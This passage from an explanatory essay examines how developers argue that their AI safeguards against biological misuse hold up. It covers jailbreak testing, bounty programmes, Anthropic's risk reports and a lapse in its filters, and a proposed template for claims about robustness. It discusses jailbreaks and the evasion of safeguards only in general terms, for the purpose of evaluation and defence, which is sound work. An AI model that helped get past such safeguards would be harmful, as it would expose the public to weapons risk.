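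Scoring errors can also produce a count of zero. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, they found that it missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks. If it missed as many in the main test, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. They argue that these errors don't affect how the models compare, which is plausible, but that doesn't show that a count of zero is accurate.

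Shah and colleagues recognise that their own failure to misuse a model doesn't show that a more determined attacker would fail, so they propose giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack. This should make the test harder to pass, but nobody can say how far it makes up for the difference between the red team and such an attacker. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), measuring how well safeguards withstand novel attacks is still an active research area.

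### Updating the case after release

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for writing safety cases that mainly argue that a developer looked for problems before release and didn't find any. To show that a plane is safe, aircraft engineers cite their design decisions as well as test flights without crashes. An AI developer could similarly cite its decisions about training, such as steps to limit what the model learns about weapons.

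They want developers to start the case early in development and keep revising it until they retire the system. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical. He argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Researchers who work on safety cases also disagree about how much the cases will help, according to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*.

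A safety case is dynamic if the developer revises it as new evidence arrives. The one by Clymer and colleagues is partly dynamic, because the red team keeps testing after release and its results feed into the uplift model. Suppose the red team in the earlier illustration finds a jailbreak that cuts the time spent evading safeguards from 90 days to 10. A novice then needs 70 days instead of 150, and the company can recalculate the risk immediately.

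The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, made seven recommendations in 2026 for judging safeguards against biological misuse. In GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, they fall under four principles:

| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability | Report results on shared tests, including how often safeguards block harmless requests, how easily attackers can bypass them and how well the model then performs |
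| Deployment | Report on each major configuration separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms |
| Change over time | State how safeguards must strengthen as the model becomes more helpful to attackers, and how the developer reassesses them after new findings |
| Scientific use | Give vetted researchers access as models improve, with extra oversight if this means fewer restrictions |

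Shared tests would let outsiders compare companies, which they mostly can't do now. But a shared test that stays the same is a static evaluation, and developers could adjust their safeguards to pass it. Reporting how easily attackers can bypass a system, as recommended, is more useful for security if the attackers can adapt. GovAI also notes that current evaluations leave out parts of the defence, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results for all the parts into overall "safeguard levels".

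### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* contains an argument of this kind. Anthropic judged that its models' contribution to the risk of known chemical and biological weapons was very low but not negligible. For its most capable models, the argument depends on safeguards. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. To get them, that person would need what Anthropic had called a "highly effective universal jailbreak" in 2025, one that gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field.

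Anthropic had previously predicted that jailbreaks like this would be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days. As of February, it knew of no public ones since launching its upgraded filters in May 2025, counting a jailbreak as public if an internet search could easily find it. An average of more than 100 people a month had been looking for jailbreaks through its bounty programme, which paid up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

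This is encouraging but limited evidence. By the same reasoning we applied to the thousand failed attacks, seeing none in nine months is compatible with an average of one every three months. The bounty hunters and other outside testers also found jailbreaks that weren't public, and Anthropic acknowledged that fixing these took longer than it had hoped. It said it was working on faster fixes and would return to the subject in its next report.

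Anthropic had also reduced its use of slower checks on finished conversations, which were part of its 2025 plan for finding jailbreaks, because it hadn't found them useful enough to act on. It now depends more on bounty hunters and on contractors who search the dark web, who may not hear about a jailbreak that its finder keeps private. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because extensive testing had found few universal jailbreaks and most of those seemed to make the model less capable.

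In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its next report that its bioweapon filters hadn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as more serious than the report's higher estimate of risk from misaligned AI, which got most of the attention. The filters were still off for these chats when Anthropic made its February argument. This may have added little risk, since a company can identify its contractors more easily than members of the public. But it contradicts the premise that safeguards stay in place, and even a perfect test of the filters wouldn't have revealed it.

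Outside reviewers might have found the gap sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but hadn't. Such reviews can lead to changes. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to update the public version in response.

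### A form of words for robustness claims

When people doubted the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, government officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Officials would have had more to work with if the developer had stated in advance exactly what it claimed and what would make it withdraw the claim. A developer could use this form:

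> On **date**, **this system in this configuration** withstood **this set of attacks** by people who knew **this much** about it and had **this budget** and **this many attempts**. We estimate that such an attacker has at most **this chance** of **this outcome**. If an attack succeeds, we expect to detect it within **this time** and block it within **this further time**. This claim expires on **date**. We will withdraw it earlier if **this event** happens.

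The form gives separate times for detection and blocking because a company could otherwise promise a one-day response that begins only when it notices the attack. The list of tested attacks should include the date of the newest methods. A developer with a certificate can replace this list with the set of attacks that the proof covers.

Outsiders should be able to check whether the event that would lead a developer to withdraw its robustness claim has occurred. Anthropic's published draft scale for cyber jailbreaks could help. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The developer could promise to withdraw its claim if a jailbreak rated 3 or higher remained unfixed for a week.

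Someone independent would need to assign the rating, because a developer has an incentive to choose a 2. The rating also changes over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. It would score 0 today, because every scanner detects it.

Anthropic's February report contains a claim that would benefit from this treatment. The company concluded it had made a strong enough case that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its models. The preceding pages are more careful, but the conclusion itself has no limits on attempts or time. The part about products could instead read as follows, with letters for figures that Anthropic would need to supply:

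> As of February 2026, we know of no public universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons from the Claude models protected by our filters. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 people a month have searched for one using eight test questions, for up to $45,000 each. They knew K about the filters and made N attempts. They and other testers found J private jailbreaks. We took a median of D days to detect these and F days to fix them. We expect public universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five. This claim covers people without specialist training who would need help for several weeks. It does not cover experts, people who need only one session, or users we have exempted from the filters. It expires on 31 August 2026. We will withdraw it earlier if a public universal jailbreak works for more than seven days, or if we find that the filters were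 off for a group we have not listed.

The expiry date follows from Anthropic's plan to publish a report every three to six months, but the seven-day limit is only a suggestion. Under the last condition, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the claim as soon as it noticed the gap in its contractors' chats. Under the original wording, outsiders had no clear way to tell whether the gap mattered.

### Attacks nobody has thought of

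Critics can object that a safety case can't account for attacks that don't exist yet. New attacks have often surprised designers and broken their defences, so any case that assumes the safeguards will hold seems unsound.

The objection succeeds against a claim that safeguards will keep working indefinitely. Clymer and colleagues make a weaker claim, that risk will stay below a threshold because the company keeps checking and responding. No jailbreak can get more help from a model than the model would give without safeguards. The company can therefore calculate the risk during the time before it responds by assuming that the safeguards fail completely.

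In the earlier illustration, novices succeed 0.1 times a year with working safeguards and 0.5 times a year with an unprotected chatbot. Over six months, the expected number of successes is 0.05 if the safeguards hold. If an unknown attack defeats them on the first day and the company takes two months to detect and fix it, the expected number is still only about 0.12, even if risk rises to the unprotected level immediately. The company can calculate this without knowing how the attack works.

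The argument does depend on an estimate of how dangerous the unprotected model is, and that estimate may become too low as people find better ways to use the model. It also depends on a guess about how many people would exploit the failure. If a public jailbreak led to five times as many attempts during those two months, the expected number would rise to 0.45. The two-month limit depends on the company noticing an attack unlike any it had seen before.

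The reply is therefore convincing for slow projects that depend on a hosted model, provided the company can detect new jailbreaks and is willing to restrict access. It fails for harms that take only a few days, because the company then has to show that its safeguards will withstand unknown attacks, and no number of failed attempts to break them can show that.
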